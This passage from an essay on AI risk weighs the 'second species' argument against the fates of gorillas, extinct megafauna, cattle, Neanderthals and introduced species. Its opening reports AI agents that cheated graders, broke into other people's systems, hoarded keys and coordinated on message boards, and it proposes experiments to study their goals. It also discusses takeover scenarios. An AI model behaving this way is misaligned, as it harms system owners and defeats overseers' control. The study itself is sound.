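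Experiments could help separate the two explanations. Researchers could tell such agents that nobody will check how they got their answers. If the agents' only goal is a passing grade, they should submit their answers and stop. If they kept gaining access to other people's systems, that would be much stronger evidence of an independent goal. Researchers could also give them tasks they can finish with days to spare and see what they do with the extra time.

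Researchers could also train a similar model without rewarding any cheating. If the behaviour disappeared, that would support OpenAI's account, but the original agents could still have had desires, learned from those rewards. To find out whether a goal survives contrary instructions, researchers would need to forbid the behaviour explicitly and leave the rest of the software unchanged, ideally without giving the agents any reason to suspect a test.

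The Decoder reports that METR wants investigations of such incidents to examine whether particular training runs reinforced the behaviour, and whether the agents would do worse things in other circumstances. METR's August investigation covered neither. METR also couldn't question the research model further, because OpenAI had deactivated and encrypted it. Outsiders could test some of this on GPT-5.6 Sol, which is publicly available, but its copies made up only about 5% of the agents in the attack.

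## Gorillas, mammoths and cattle: animals under a more intelligent species

OpenAI was able to deactivate the model behind most of the Hugging Face attack, but gorillas have no such power over people. According to the second species argument, humans would be to a superintelligence roughly what gorillas are to humans, so it matters how animals have fared under people and why.

### Four versions of the argument

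Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence* argues that the fate of gorillas now depends more on humans than on gorillas, and that humanity's fate would likewise depend on a superintelligent machine. A year later, in the talk *What happens when our computers get smarter than we are?*, he attributed this human power over other animals to intelligence. A chimpanzee is about twice as strong as a fit man, pound for pound, yet people decide what happens to chimpanzees. Technology is the immediate reason, but Bostrom traces technology to some fairly minor changes in the brain, as Yudkowsky had done in the 2011 debate. He also asked why chimpanzees haven't "flicked the off switch to humanity". He answered that they have reason to, but people foresee threats and plan around them, and a superintelligence would do this much better.

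Russell named the gorilla problem in his 2019 book *Human Compatible*. Gorillas, he wrote, have "essentially no future beyond that which we deign to allow" (quoted in *Generative AI in Cybersecurity*, 2024). In Carroll's podcast interview *Stuart Russell on Making Artificial Intelligence Compatible with Humans* (2020), he said a machine needn't beat people at everything to take control. Chimpanzees seem to have better short-term memory for digits than people do, and it doesn't help them. He added that a species can lose control without being able to foresee how, as a chimpanzee a few thousand years ago couldn't have predicted logging or the trade in wild meat. Russell thinks such details hardly matter once control has passed to a species that "really doesn't care about you".

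That phrase adds a condition, because a more intelligent species might care. Ngo makes the condition explicit by splitting the argument into four claims: people will build AIs much more intelligent than themselves, the AIs will be agents with large-scale goals, those goals will conflict with human ones, and the AIs will gain control. He is most confident in the first claim, followed by the fourth. In this form the argument relies little on the gorilla comparison and is close to the argument from agency.

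In *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, Carlsmith (2021) concludes from the comparison only that building agents much more intelligent than people is playing with fire. In a later essay, he complains that the argument presents a new species only as a threat and leaves out other relationships, such as the filmmaker Craig Foster's with a wild octopus. Foster visited her every day until she would ride on his hand, but Carlsmith points out that he had little to fear from her. With a superintelligence, people would be in the octopus's position, and any friendship would depend on what the machine wanted.

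### Mammoths and other large animals

The worst case for animals, a wave of extinctions, began about 50,000 years ago. Svenning, Lemoine and colleagues (2024), in *The late-Quaternary megafauna extinctions*, count 57 species of plant-eating land mammals that weighed at least a tonne. Only 11 survived to the year 1000: three species of elephant, four of rhinoceros, the hippopotamus, the giraffe and two wild relatives of cattle. The mammoths, the giant ground sloths and a giant marsupial all died out. Very few mammals under 10 kilograms disappeared in the same period.

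The losses came at different times in different places. Most of Australia's occurred between 60,000 and 40,000 years ago, and those in the Americas began 20,000 to 15,000 years ago. Madagascar lost its largest animals about 1,000 years ago and New Zealand about 600 years ago. Where no earlier human species had lived, the well-dated extinctions always happened around or after the time modern humans arrived.

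*Global late Quaternary megafauna extinctions linked to humans, not climate change* (Sandom, Faurby and colleagues, 2014) was the first global analysis to use country-by-country data. It compared the losses of mammals over 10 kilograms with each area's climate and history of human presence, and human history explained the pattern much better. *Worldwide Late Pleistocene and Early Holocene population declines in extant megafauna* uses the genomes of 139 surviving species to estimate their past numbers. It found that 91% of them declined, although the loss of competitors could have let them multiply. By this estimate, the total number and mass of large animals fell by 92–95% over 50,000 years. Genomes are a rough guide to past numbers, because a population that splits into isolated groups can leave a similar genetic trace to one that shrinks or grows, but that error would have to recur in most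 of the 139 species to produce this result.

Supporters of a climate explanation point to bursts of rapid warming between 56,000 and 12,000 years ago, to drying in Australia, and to models in which the land suitable for woolly mammoths shrank. Svenning and colleagues reply that earlier ice ages were just as harsh and caused no such losses. Relatives of the elephant had lived in Europe continuously for 18 million years. Most of the lost species came from temperate or tropical regions, and many could live on varied diets. The models may also underestimate where mammoths could live, because they infer this from where mammoths did live, and hunters may already have driven them out of other areas.

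Most researchers accept that people contributed to the extinctions, but some still give climate a large role. The studies that support the human explanation also aren't fully independent, because they share authors. Svenning is an author of the 2014 analysis, and Juraj Bergman, first author of the genome study, helped write the 2024 review. Saltré (2016), in *Climate change not to blame for late Quaternary megafauna extinctions in Australia*, compared extinction dates with human arrival and climate and reached a similar conclusion, though nobody has found sites there where people killed these animals. The human explanation is still much stronger, mainly because a change in climate can't easily explain extinctions that followed people's arrival on continents and islands over tens of thousands of years.

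People can hunt a species to extinction without killing many animals at once, and without intending to or knowing that they are doing it. In South America, people hunted large animals for about 10,000 years before the last of them disappeared. Large animals breed slowly, so a small extra loss is enough to wipe them out. Suppose hunting makes a population of 10,000 shrink by 1% a year. The hunters would barely notice the change in their lifetimes, but after 500 years only about 66 animals would be left.

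Africa and southern Asia lost fewer species. One explanation is that human ancestors had lived there for a very long time, so animals could adapt as the hunters slowly improved, while animals in Australia and the Americas met hunters who were already skilled. If this is right, how suddenly a newcomer arrives matters as well as how capable it is. People facing a brain in a box that became superintelligent within weeks would be as unprepared as Australia's giant marsupials were.

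### Great apes

Great apes survive, but most populations are shrinking. Samantha Strindberg and colleagues estimated in 2018 that western equatorial Africa had about 362,000 western lowland gorillas, by far the most numerous kind of gorilla, and that their number was falling by 2.7% a year, a rate that would halve it about every 25 years. The main causes are hunting for meat, the Ebola virus and the loss of forest. On Borneo, Maria Voigt and colleagues estimated that more than 100,000 orangutans disappeared between 1999 and 2015. People killed some of them directly. Others died because companies and farmers cleared the forest to get timber and land for palm oil and other crops, not to harm the orangutans.

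Mountain gorillas have done better. In 1981, researchers counted 254 in the Virunga mountains, where Rwanda, Uganda and the Democratic Republic of the Congo meet. By 2016 there were 604, and a second population in and around Uganda's Bwindi forest brought the total to 1,063. Rangers patrol for snares, vets treat injured animals, and Rwanda began charging most foreign visitors $1,500 for a permit in 2017. The gorillas have very little influence on who wins in the tension Gleiser (2014) describes between the people who illegally kill them and those who try to preserve them.

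Bostrom's sentence about gorillas is therefore true of both kinds, although one is declining and the other recovering. It shows that gorillas have lost control over their future, but not whether they will survive or have good lives.

### Cattle

The last aurochs, the wild ancestor of cattle, died in Poland in 1627, but there are now about 1.5 billion cattle. Yinon Bar-On, Rob Phillips and Ron Milo estimated in 2018 that livestock made up about 60% of the mass of all mammals, people about 36% and wild mammals about 4%. Judged only by their numbers, cattle are among the animals that have gained most from human intelligence.

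A cow can live for about 20 years, but farmers usually slaughter beef cattle before they are three, and most pigs at around six months. People also decide when the animals breed, what they eat and how long a calf stays with its mother. The welfare of a cow is hard to compare with that of an aurochs, which might starve in winter or be attacked by wolves. A cow in a good pasture may well have the better life, but a sow that spends much of her life in a crate too small to turn around in almost certainly has a worse one than a wild boar. Farmers could increase the number of animals without making their lives better, and the animals lost nearly all their freedom.

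Humanity could survive under a superintelligent AI and still fare badly. A machine that found people useful might keep billions of them alive in whatever conditions made them most useful.

### Human wants decided who survived

Europe's wolves are good evidence that intelligence alone didn't decide what happened to animals. Their number has risen by more than 1,800% since the early 1960s, and beavers and European bison have each increased by more than 16,000%. Svenning and colleagues attribute these recoveries to greater tolerance. Europeans were still more intelligent than wolves and could still shoot them, but enough people no longer wanted the wolves dead.

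People's treatment of animals falls into five rough kinds, each with a possible equivalent under a superintelligent machine.

| What happened | Animals | The equivalent for people |
|---|---|---|
| Hunting | Mammoths, western lowland gorillas | The machine attacks people because it wants something they have or sees them as a threat |
| Loss of habitat | Orangutans | It takes the land, energy or materials that people live on |
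| Use | Cattle, pigs | It keeps people because it needs their work |
| Indifference | Most moths | It wants nothing that people need, and leaves them alone |
| Protection | Mountain gorillas, Europe's wolves | It wants people to survive |

Indifference to a species can leave it unharmed or destroy its habitat. Few people care about any particular species of moth, and most moths are fine until someone wants to build a car park on their meadow. The paperclip maximiser is just as indifferent to people, but it always needs more land and materials, so it would eventually take the ones people need to live.

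Protection is the only one of the five that reliably gives animals both survival and decent lives, and it came late and unevenly. Even now, about 47% of living mammal species weighing 10 kilograms or more are vulnerable, endangered or critically endangered. Still, humans both hunt and protect gorillas, and the protectors are no less intelligent than the hunters. The record supports the fear of being weaker than another species, but it doesn't show that the stronger species must be hostile.

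### Was it really intelligence?

All this assumes that people hold their position because of their intelligence. AI Impacts lists the objection that elephants are much more intelligent than moths but don't clearly dominate them. Carlsmith similarly points out that chimpanzees are much more intelligent than mice but have never controlled what happens to mice.

These examples refute the rule that a more intelligent species always controls less intelligent ones. A defender of the rule can reply that intelligence brings control only above some threshold, such as the ability to invent weapons or plan years ahead. That is plausible, but only one living species has crossed the threshold, so we can't learn from living animals what happens when one species is far above it and another only just above. Neanderthals are the nearest case. The gap between a superintelligence and people might resemble the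 one between people and chimpanzees, or it might resemble the one between chimpanzees and mice, where the more intelligent species doesn't control the other.

People don't control every animal they would like to. Cities have fought rats for centuries with poor results, but rats are small, breed within months and live on what people throw away. Humans reproduce very slowly, and most adults weigh more than 45 kilograms, a threshold palaeontologists often use for megafauna. If a superintelligence wanted to be rid of us, our size and slow reproduction would make us more like mammoths than rats, though there are over eight billion of us and we can at least see the danger coming.

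Richards, Agüera y Arcas and colleagues, writing in *Noema* in 2023, deny that superior intelligence is the key factor in extinctions. Their example is the spread of plants in the Late Devonian, more than 350 million years ago. Plants changed the atmosphere, which may have helped to wipe out three quarters of all species, many of them presumably more intelligent than plants. This is a good reason not to assume that the cleverest species wins, but it's less reassuring about AI, because it means that a newcomer can destroy others without being clever or wanting to. Richards and colleagues add that one species usually destroys another by competing for its resources, hunting it or changing its environment, and that AI does none of these at present. They are right about today's AI, which depends on people for its chips and electricity, but the scenario concerns a machine that might no longer need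 people.

The second objection on the AI Impacts list is that "cognitive abilities" is too vague. A calculator is better than anyone at arithmetic, but that gives it no power over people. *Natural, Artificial, and Human Intelligences* (2025) illustrates how many things the word "intelligence" covers. Crows and their relatives seem to solve problems about as well as chimpanzees do. A homing pigeon can find its way across country, but we don't call it a genius for that, because nearly every homing pigeon can. Carlsmith avoids some of this vagueness by listing the abilities he means, including planning, learning, communicating and remembering. A machine better than people at all of these would clearly be very different from a calculator. But it is unclear which of these abilities gave humans their power, and so which ones to worry about in a machine that has only some of them.

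The most serious objection is that human power over other animals may come more from culture than from individual intelligence. Carlsmith notes that a single human with no education or help would probably do worse than a chimpanzee in many environments. Russell told Carroll that in some sense intelligence "isn't really in the individual human", because people inherit ready-made actions, from sending an email to getting a PhD, that no one person could have invented. The extinctions also support this objection. Earlier human species hunted very large animals too, but widespread, severe losses mostly began with modern humans, and Svenning and colleagues suggest that growing populations and changes in culture explain the difference.

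If power comes from culture, a single clever machine might be as helpless as a single clever human. But an AI can inherit human culture by reading it, as language models already do, without a 20-year childhood first. Carlsmith points out that AIs can also form groups and invent technology, so they could build a culture of their own. The agents on OpenAI's message boards had begun to do this in a crude way.

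The first reply is good but incomplete, because a lot of human culture isn't written down, such as a welder's skill, the trust between a firm and its suppliers, and existing factories. A machine could read everything about making chips and still need a chip factory. Making the second reply mostly means giving up the assumption of a single self-contained machine. Russell thinks it extremely unlikely that a superintelligence would be housed in a single robot, and expects it to draw on a large share of the world's cloud computing. So the objection weakens the case against a brain in a basement much more than the case against advanced AI in general.

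*Smart Enough to Go Extinct?* (2026) questions whether general intelligence is good even for the species that has it. Intelligence might let a species prevent a mass extinction, but no species has yet shown that it can save itself, and people have used their intelligence to build nuclear weapons. Human dominance may be brief, but mammoths are already extinct. Similarly, a superintelligence that eventually destroyed itself could still destroy people first.

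### Gorillas did not design people

Carlsmith thinks the most important difference between the two cases is that people will control much of how they build and train AI, or as Bostrom puts it, "we get to make the first move". Chimpanzees did nothing to steer human evolution, so they had no say in whether humans would enjoy their company.

This is a large advantage, but nobody knows whether it is large enough, and Carlsmith leaves that question open. Having designers did not stop some programs from learning to hoard keys or cheat graders.

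Breeding domestic animals is the nearest precedent for designing another creature's desires. People turned wolves into dogs over many generations by keeping the tame ones and killing or driving off the rest. They could recover from hundreds of failures because a bad-tempered dog could not take control from them. AI developers can recover from such failures only while their systems stay weak.

Russell told Carroll that nature offers few good cases of a weaker species controlling a stronger one. Within a single species, though, a baby can get two much stronger and more intelligent adults out of bed several times a night, because most parents badly want it to be well. Evolution gave parents that desire before the baby was born, but people would have to give a superintelligent AI a similar desire for humans to be well while they could still correct their mistakes.

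## Neanderthals and modern humans: two intelligent species in one niche

Gorillas and mammoths differ from people in so many ways that it is hard to tell how much human intelligence contributed to their fate. Neanderthals are a better test because they were more like us. They made tools, hunted large animals in groups and lived in Eurasia for more than 300,000 years. Then modern humans spread into the same regions and hunted much the same animals, and the Neanderthals disappeared within several thousand years.

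### Overlap, disappearance and interbreeding

Most researchers think Neanderthals disappeared about 40,000 years ago. The last sites are hard to date, because a trace of modern carbon makes an old bone look much younger. According to *Comparing fitness and drift explanations of Neanderthal replacement* (2018), some researchers date the last sites in Spain and Portugal to about 30,000 years ago, while others attribute those dates to contamination and favor 41,000 to 42,000 years ago. *Regional impacts of climate change and its relevance to human evolution* dates the last Neanderthals of southern Iberia to about 36,000 years ago, before modern humans had settled there.

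Estimates of how long the two species overlapped depend partly on the area. GeekWeek's *Przełom w badaniach nad neandertalczykami* gives 2,600 to 5,400 years for Europe. *A parsimonious neutral model suggests Neanderthal replacement was determined by migration* (Kolodny and Feldman, 2017) gives 10,000 to 15,000 years for Europe and the Levant together. Modern humans also seem to have arrived in Europe more than once. UNIAN's *Neanderthals Did Not Go Extinct Because of the Climate* mentions a modern human child's tooth, about 54,000 years old, from the Mandrin cave in France, where layers from the two species alternate.

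The two species also had children together. According to UNIAN, a Princeton team led by Joshua Akey identified at least three periods of interbreeding, about 200,000–250,000, 100,000–120,000 and 50,000–60,000 years ago. People with ancestors from outside Africa still carry some Neanderthal DNA, usually about 2%.

### Competitive exclusion

A common explanation for the Neanderthals' extinction is competitive exclusion, the ecological result that two species limited by the same resources cannot both persist indefinitely. In *Neanderthal Extinction by Competitive Exclusion*, Banks, d'Errico and colleagues (2008) combined archaeological sites with simulations of the ancient climate to work out where Neanderthals and modern humans could each live. They found that the two species used similar niches.

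The standard mathematics comes from Alfred Lotka and Vito Volterra, who worked on it separately in the 1920s. Call the resident species 1 and the newcomer species 2. Their numbers change according to two equations:

dN₁/dt = r₁N₁ × [1 − (N₁ + α₁₂N₂) / K₁]

dN₂/dt = r₂N₂ × [1 − (N₂ + α₂₁N₁) / K₂]

- N₁ and N₂ are the two populations, t is time, and dN₁/dt and dN₂/dt are the rates at which the populations grow or shrink.
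- r₁ and r₂ are the growth rates per head when there is plenty of room.
- K₁ and K₂ are the carrying capacities, the numbers each species would reach alone.
- α₁₂ is the effect of one newcomer on the resident's growth, measured against the effect of one more resident. α₂₁ is the effect of one resident on the newcomer's growth, measured in the same way. If α₁₂ is 0.8, ten newcomers take up as much of the resident's room as eight extra residents would.

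Suppose the resident species alone reaches 1,000, the newcomer species alone reaches 1,500, and both coefficients are 0.8. If a few newcomers arrive when the country is full of residents, the residents take up only 0.8 × 1,000 = 800 of the newcomers' 1,500 places, so the newcomers multiply. Once there are 1,500 newcomers, they take up 0.8 × 1,500 = 1,200 places, more than the residents' 1,000, so the resident species shrinks until it dies out.

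Now suppose the two species' diets overlap less, so that both coefficients are 0.5. Even 1,500 newcomers take up only 750 of the resident's 1,000 places, so a small resident population can still grow. The populations settle where N₁ + 0.5N₂ = 1,000 and N₂ + 0.5N₁ = 1,500, which gives about 333 residents and 1,333 newcomers. The resident species survives but loses two thirds of its population.

The newcomer had the same advantage in both cases, and only the overlap in needs changed. In general, the newcomer displaces the resident if α₁₂ × K₂ is greater than K₁, as long as it can get established. With a coefficient of 0.8, it needs a carrying capacity more than 25% above the resident's, and with 0.5, it needs more than double. If the two species need exactly the same things, so that both coefficients are 1, a newcomer with a carrying capacity of 1,001 will eventually eliminate a resident with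 a carrying capacity of 1,000. The growth rates affect only how long this takes.

Real species live in varied places and can change what they eat, so exclusion is less common in nature than in the equations. *Neanderthal coexistence with Homo sapiens in Europe* notes that competitors can coexist if the balance of resources and niches is right.

### A cultural advantage

A few modern humans entering a continent full of Neanderthals might have struggled even if they were better hunters. In the equations, the species that is already more numerous tends to win when both coefficients are well above 1, which can happen when each group drives the other off good hunting grounds.

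Gilpin, Feldman and Aoki (2016), in *An ecocultural model predicts Neanderthal extinction through competition with modern humans*, added culture to the Lotka-Volterra equations. In their model, a larger population can maintain more skills, which in turn help it feed more people. Popular Archaeology reports that a small group of modern humans could completely displace a larger Neanderthal population if the humans' cultural lead was big enough.

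The lead doesn't require better brains, since one group can know more than another of equal ability. But the model shows only that a large enough lead would have let modern humans replace Neanderthals, not that they had one. Gilpin and colleagues say that most archaeologists think modern humans had a higher level of culture, but acknowledge that a sizable minority disagree.

### No advantage at all

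Kolodny and Feldman asked whether modern humans needed any advantage to replace Neanderthals. Their model has two regions, Africa and Europe (including the Levant), each with room for a fixed number of bands. At each step, one random band dies out and a copy of another band from the same region, of either species, takes its territory. Occasionally a band from Africa gets a chance to settle in Europe. The simulation runs until one species is extinct.

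If bands migrate only out of Africa, the Neanderthals always die out, however rare migration is. If the last band of modern humans in Europe dies out, another can arrive later, but no other Neanderthals can replace the last ones. It is like a long series of fair bets in which only one player can borrow money after going broke.

Neanderthals also do badly when migration goes both ways. Kolodny and Feldman simulated a Europe with a tenth of Africa's population and equal numbers of migrants in each direction. Neanderthals took over in only about 10% of runs.

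The timing is also consistent with pure chance, at least under fairly ordinary assumptions. If Europe had 5,000 people living in bands of 50, and the two species coexisted for 12,000 years, then by Kolodny and Feldman's reasoning chance could be enough if a territory changed hands at least about once every 500 years. If they coexisted for only 5,000 years, a territory would have to change hands about once every 200 years. That is more demanding but not absurd, though nobody has measured how often Neanderthal bands died out.

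The model can also be tested against changes in the modern human population over time. If chance dominated, modern humans might have become fairly common in Europe and then declined before finally taking over, whereas with a strong advantage they should have kept increasing once established. The alternating layers at Mandrin look more like the pattern expected from chance, but one cave can't show how common modern humans were across the continent.

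Kolodny and Feldman think it highly likely that some differences between the species affected survival, but they argue that the Neanderthals' disappearance alone can't prove that modern humans were superior. This seems right. However, their model assumes Africa's larger population and the direction of migration, and any advantage that helped produce them would be hidden in those assumptions.

### The trouble with being few

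In *Inbreeding, Allee effects and stochasticity might be sufficient*, Vaesen, Scherjon and colleagues (2019) simulated Neanderthal populations without modern humans. They used software that conservation biologists use for endangered animals, and based the Neanderthals' birth and death rates on those of recent hunter-gatherers. They started with populations of 50 to 5,000 and ran each simulation ten times, with each run covering 10,000 years.

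In the simulations, inbreeding alone threatened only the populations of 50. A more serious problem was the Allee effect, in which a sparse population breeds more slowly, for example because people struggle to find mates. A population of 1,000 died out in all ten runs if women had a child about every four years instead of every three. That is a small change, since average intervals among recent hunter-gatherers range from 2.3 to 5.4 years. Some of these groups survived with births that far apart, which suggests that the result depends heavily on the assumed death rates.

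*Living on the edge* reaches a similar conclusion using a different method. In its model, a fall of less than 1.5% in the survival of the youngest children leads to extinction in under 2,000 years, and a fall of 0.4% leads to extinction in 10,000. A new disease that cut infant survival by 10% would have wiped out the Neanderthals much faster than the archaeological record suggests. Violence could have emptied some areas, but Neanderthals lived too far apart for it to explain their disappearance everywhere.

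Small numbers alone don't easily explain why Neanderthals lasted until modern humans arrived and then died out, because their population had already been small for hundreds of thousands of years. Vaesen and colleagues cite genetic estimates of an effective population (roughly, the number of breeding adults that would account for the genetic variety) of only 3,000 to 3,900, and Akey's team has since lowered its own estimate from 3,400 to 2,400. Vaesen and colleagues suggest that modern humans may have settled between Neanderthal groups and cut them off from one another, which would explain the timing without any competition for food.

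New DNA evidence further weakens inbreeding as an explanation for the Neanderthals' extinction. In *The Neanderthal extinction mystery just got even stranger*, Day (2026) reports on 27 Neanderthals who lived in Belgium and France between 49,000 and 40,000 years ago. Researchers found almost no mating between close relatives, even first cousins. *Genetic diversity of late Neanderthals in northwestern Europe* concludes that these groups were more diverse and better connected than the well-studied Neanderthals of the Altai mountains in Siberia.

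Other recent work found low diversity. According to Live Science's *'Major disruption in Neanderthal history'*, nearly all late European Neanderthals belonged to one maternal lineage, which spread from southwestern France after about 65,000 years ago. The two findings are compatible because a population can descend from a few ice age survivors and, many generations later, be large enough that people don't need to have children with their cousins.

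### Climate and broken connections

Europe's climate swung sharply in these millennia, and food became especially scarce between 45,000 and 40,000 years ago. In November 2026, Marco Vidal-Cordasco and colleagues published thousands of simulations designed to separate the effect of climate from that of modern humans. They estimated how much food was available in each part of Europe between 55,000 and 27,000 years ago, then simulated groups growing, moving and competing for it.

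Bad climate emptied some regions of Neanderthals but rarely the whole continent. Infobae's *Cómo el Homo sapiens habría sellado el destino de los neandertales* (2026) reports that Neanderthals survived in 98% of simulations in which modern humans remained few, even when the environment changed severely. Once modern humans multiplied and spread, the Neanderthals' risk of extinction rose sharply. Modern humans competed for food and occupied land that Neanderthals had left in cold periods and would otherwise have resettled, which raised the risk even without better technology or fighting.

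Contact between groups greatly affected Neanderthals' risk of extinction. For Neanderthals with low birth rates, *Вымирание неандертальцев* puts the risk at 16% if groups moved around a lot and 98.2% if they were isolated.

The simulations also suggest that modern humans could live at higher densities than Neanderthals. Infobae's *La expansión del Homo sapiens determinó la desaparición del neandertal* (2026) puts the difference at about 25%, while *Вымирание неандертальцев* gives an average of 35%. In the Lotka-Volterra equations, a 25% advantage is enough for exclusion if α₁₂ is above 0.8, and a 35% advantage is enough if α₁₂ is above about 0.74. So a modest advantage would be enough if the two species needed nearly the same things.

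Other models differ on how much competition mattered. *Supercomputer model simulations reveal cause of Neanderthal extinction* (Popular Archaeology) describes simulations in which only competition, not abrupt climate change or interbreeding, explains such a rapid disappearance. *Spatial resilience and population replacement in Europe during MIS 3* (Burke, Pomeroy and colleagues, 2026) tests how well the areas of Europe that could support each species were linked. *Why Did the Neanderthals Disappear?* (St-Cyr-Leroux, 2026) reports that neither climate nor direct competition was enough by itself, and that stronger links between groups may have helped modern humans outlast Neanderthals. The two species may hardly have met in Iberia, where most runs of the model described in *Climate driven model explores Neanderthal and modern human overlap in Iberia* (Schreiber, 2025) show too little overlap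 for them to interact.

A simulation that includes competition for food can show that competition would have been enough to drive Neanderthals extinct, but not that it did. Still, there is a good case that climate alone wasn't the cause. Neanderthals had lived through earlier ice ages, and *Climate change in Europe between 90 and 50 kyr BP* finds that their numbers fell while the territory that suited them stayed the same size or grew. Most likely, they were few and scattered, the climate made this worse, and modern humans prevented them from recovering.

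### Were modern humans more intelligent?

Neanderthal skulls are longer and lower than ours. *Neanderthals may have been just as smart as modern human peers* (Cottier, 2026) describes how some researchers estimated the size of brain regions from skull shape and inferred that Neanderthals had weak language, poor self-control and unremarkable memory.

In April 2026, Tom Schoenemann and colleagues tested how much such differences matter by comparing brain scans of 100 Han Chinese people and 100 Americans of European ancestry. In nearly 70% of the brain regions compared, the two living groups differed more from each other than Neanderthals did from early modern humans, as Live Science's *Neanderthals' brains weren't to blame for their demise, new study suggests* reports. Nobody regards the differences between the living groups as important to human evolution, so it would be strange to treat smaller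 ones as the reason Neanderthals went extinct. One of the largest differences between Neanderthals and early modern humans was in an area linked to attention and inhibition, but brain anatomy predicts ability so weakly that Schoenemann thinks any gap in thinking would have been very small.

This is good evidence that we shouldn't infer stupidity from a skull, but weaker evidence that Neanderthals and modern humans thought alike. Brain tissue doesn't fossilise, and two brains of the same size can be wired differently.

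The best evidence that modern humans had a mental advantage is what they left behind. Around the time Neanderthals disappeared and over the next 10,000 years, art became much more common in Europe, tools became more varied and complex, and in many places the population grew two- to tenfold. Kolodny and Feldman are cautious about this evidence because the two species' tools in the Levant were indistinguishable before the takeover. The full set of new skills also reached Siberia, East Asia and Australia only 10,000 to 20,000 years later, although modern humans with the same brains lived there. They suggest that moving into new territory and meeting another species may have caused the burst of invention, in which case the inventions couldn't have started the takeover.

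The evidence is consistent with a small difference in intelligence but gives little support to a large one, let alone one as large as the gap between people and chimpanzees. Schoenemann and colleagues doubt that a small difference could have mattered in so short a time. *Living on the edge* suggests that it could, if it saved even one more child in a hundred. But a warmer coat, a broader diet or friendlier neighbours could have mattered in the same way, so we can't tell from the extinction which advantage was decisive.

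### What the case supports

The Neanderthals' disappearance is strong evidence that newcomers can displace an intelligent species without hating it or intending to. Modern humans' best-supported advantages over Neanderthals are larger numbers and better connections between groups, so the case is only weak evidence that greater intelligence causes such displacement.

That is only slightly reassuring about AI. An AI that could copy itself and share what it learned would have both advantages. It might also be far more intelligent than people, whereas modern humans were not far more intelligent than Neanderthals. A single brain in a box would have neither advantage at first. The equations use the number of individuals, but for one machine the relevant quantity would be how much land, energy and material it used. The machine would displace people only if it wanted enough of what they need.

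Neanderthals also had thousands of years to respond, while people facing a superintelligent AI might have only weeks. The extra time helped them little, because each generation would have seen only a few more strangers and a few more empty camps than the one before.

### What interbreeding does to "replacement"

Some scientists prefer to say that modern humans assimilated the Neanderthals. *A simple analytical model for Neanderthal disappearance due to genetic dilution* works out how this could happen when small groups from a much larger population keep joining Neanderthal communities. Suppose nobody is driven out, but newcomers supply 1% of a community's ancestry in each generation. After 300 generations, or about 7,500 years, only about 5% of the original ancestry (0.99³⁰⁰) is left.

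This probably didn't happen everywhere. If dilution had been the main cause, the last Neanderthals should have carried more and more modern human DNA. Playtech's *Nu erau condamnați genetic* reports that the late Neanderthals of Belgium and France show no sign of recent modern human ancestry, although modern humans had already reached Europe. Some children of mixed couples clearly grew up among modern humans, because their descendants are alive today. Researchers have found far fewer traces of such children among Neanderthals.

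"Replacement" therefore describes what happened to Neanderthal communities and their way of life, but not quite what happened to Neanderthal families, some of which have living descendants. Six billion people with 2% Neanderthal DNA each carry as much of it in total as 120 million Neanderthals would. Vaesen and colleagues cite an estimate of 5,000 to 70,000 for the whole Neanderthal population. By this measure Neanderthals, like cattle, have been extremely successful, but no Neanderthals are left to benefit.

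People and a machine couldn't have children together. If a machine carried on human knowledge and values, someone who cares mainly about those might still call that assimilation, but it wouldn't help the people the machine displaced.

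## Introduced species: how often a newcomer removes a resident

The Neanderthals are only one case, so they can't show how often newcomers harm the species whose niche they enter. People have carried tens of thousands of species of plants, animals and microbes to new places, which gives a much larger sample. Few of these newcomers were more intelligent than the residents they met, so the sample is good evidence of how often newcomers do harm in general, but only indirect evidence about more intelligent ones.

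### How many newcomers do harm

Many introduced species never establish a population that survives without further releases. In 1996 the ecologists Mark Williamson and Alastair Fitter proposed the "tens rule", under which roughly one imported species in ten escapes into the wild, one in ten of those establishes, and one in ten of those becomes a pest, or one import in 1,000. Vertebrates succeed much more often. Jonathan Jeschke and David Strayer found in 2005 that about half of the vertebrates people had moved between Europe and North America established, and more than half of those spread.

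The largest survey comes from IPBES, an intergovernmental body that reviews research on biodiversity. Its *Summary for policymakers of the thematic assessment of invasive alien species* (Roy, Pauchard and colleagues, 2023) counts more than 37,000 established alien species and reports evidence of harm from more than 3,500 of them, or about one in ten. The share is 6% for plants, 11% for microbes, 14% for vertebrates and 22% for invertebrates. At least 218 introduced species, about 0.6% of those that established, have wiped out a native species somewhere.

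Introduced species contributed to 60% of recorded global extinctions of plants and animals, and were the only known cause of 16%. Their share can be this large even if very few introductions cause an extinction, just as drunk drivers can cause a large share of fatal crashes even though very few drunk drives end in one.

The share of newcomers that do harm is the more useful number for predicting what a particular newcomer will do. By that measure, "occasionally disastrous" describes introduced species as a whole better than "often bad."

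### Predators, diseases and competitors

The ecologist Mark Davis argued in 2003 that competition from introduced species rarely drives resident species extinct, and that predators and diseases are much more dangerous. This bears on the argument from other species, which is partly about competition.

Jessica Gurevitch and Dianna Padilla went further in 2004 and questioned whether introduced species were a major cause of extinction. Among 762 extinct species in the Red List, the main international database of threatened species, they found introduced species listed as a cause for fewer than 2%. A year later Miguel Clavero and Emili García-Berthou replied that the database often gave no cause. Of 680 extinct animals, they could find causes for only 170, and introduced species played a part in 91 of those. Much of the disagreement is therefore about how to treat extinctions with no known cause,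 since those 91 animals are 54% of the 170 with a known cause but 13% of all 680.

Later work mostly supports Clavero and García-Berthou on how many extinctions involve introduced species, and Davis on how those species cause them. Céline Bellard and colleagues reported in 2016 that introduced species were the most common threat listed for vertebrates that had died out since 1500. That year, Tim Doherty and colleagues estimated that introduced mammalian predators, especially cats and rats, had contributed to 58% of modern extinctions among birds, mammals and reptiles.

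Plants are a good test of competition because they rarely eat one another. New Zealand has about 2,000 native plant species, and people have introduced roughly as many that now grow wild there. Only about three of the native species have died out.

Competition still does a lot of lesser harm. Roy and colleagues attribute 24% of documented harm to native species to competition, 18% to predation and 12% to plant-eating. The largest share, 27%, comes from changes to the ecosystem itself, such as its soil or water. North American beavers, for example, transform the habitats they settle in, which harms many native species.

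This is mildly reassuring about a machine that needs only some of what people need, but much less so about one that attacks people or remakes their surroundings. The paperclip maximiser is more like a beaver than a rival plant because it would remake its surroundings, though unlike a beaver with a finished pond, it would not stop.

### What the counts leave out

Failed introductions leave few traces, so the recorded share of introduced species that establish is probably too high. The recorded share that do harm is probably too low, because harm is counted only if somebody has studied the species. Only 7% of reported impacts come from Africa, against 34% from the Americas, and harm in Africa is probably underreported.

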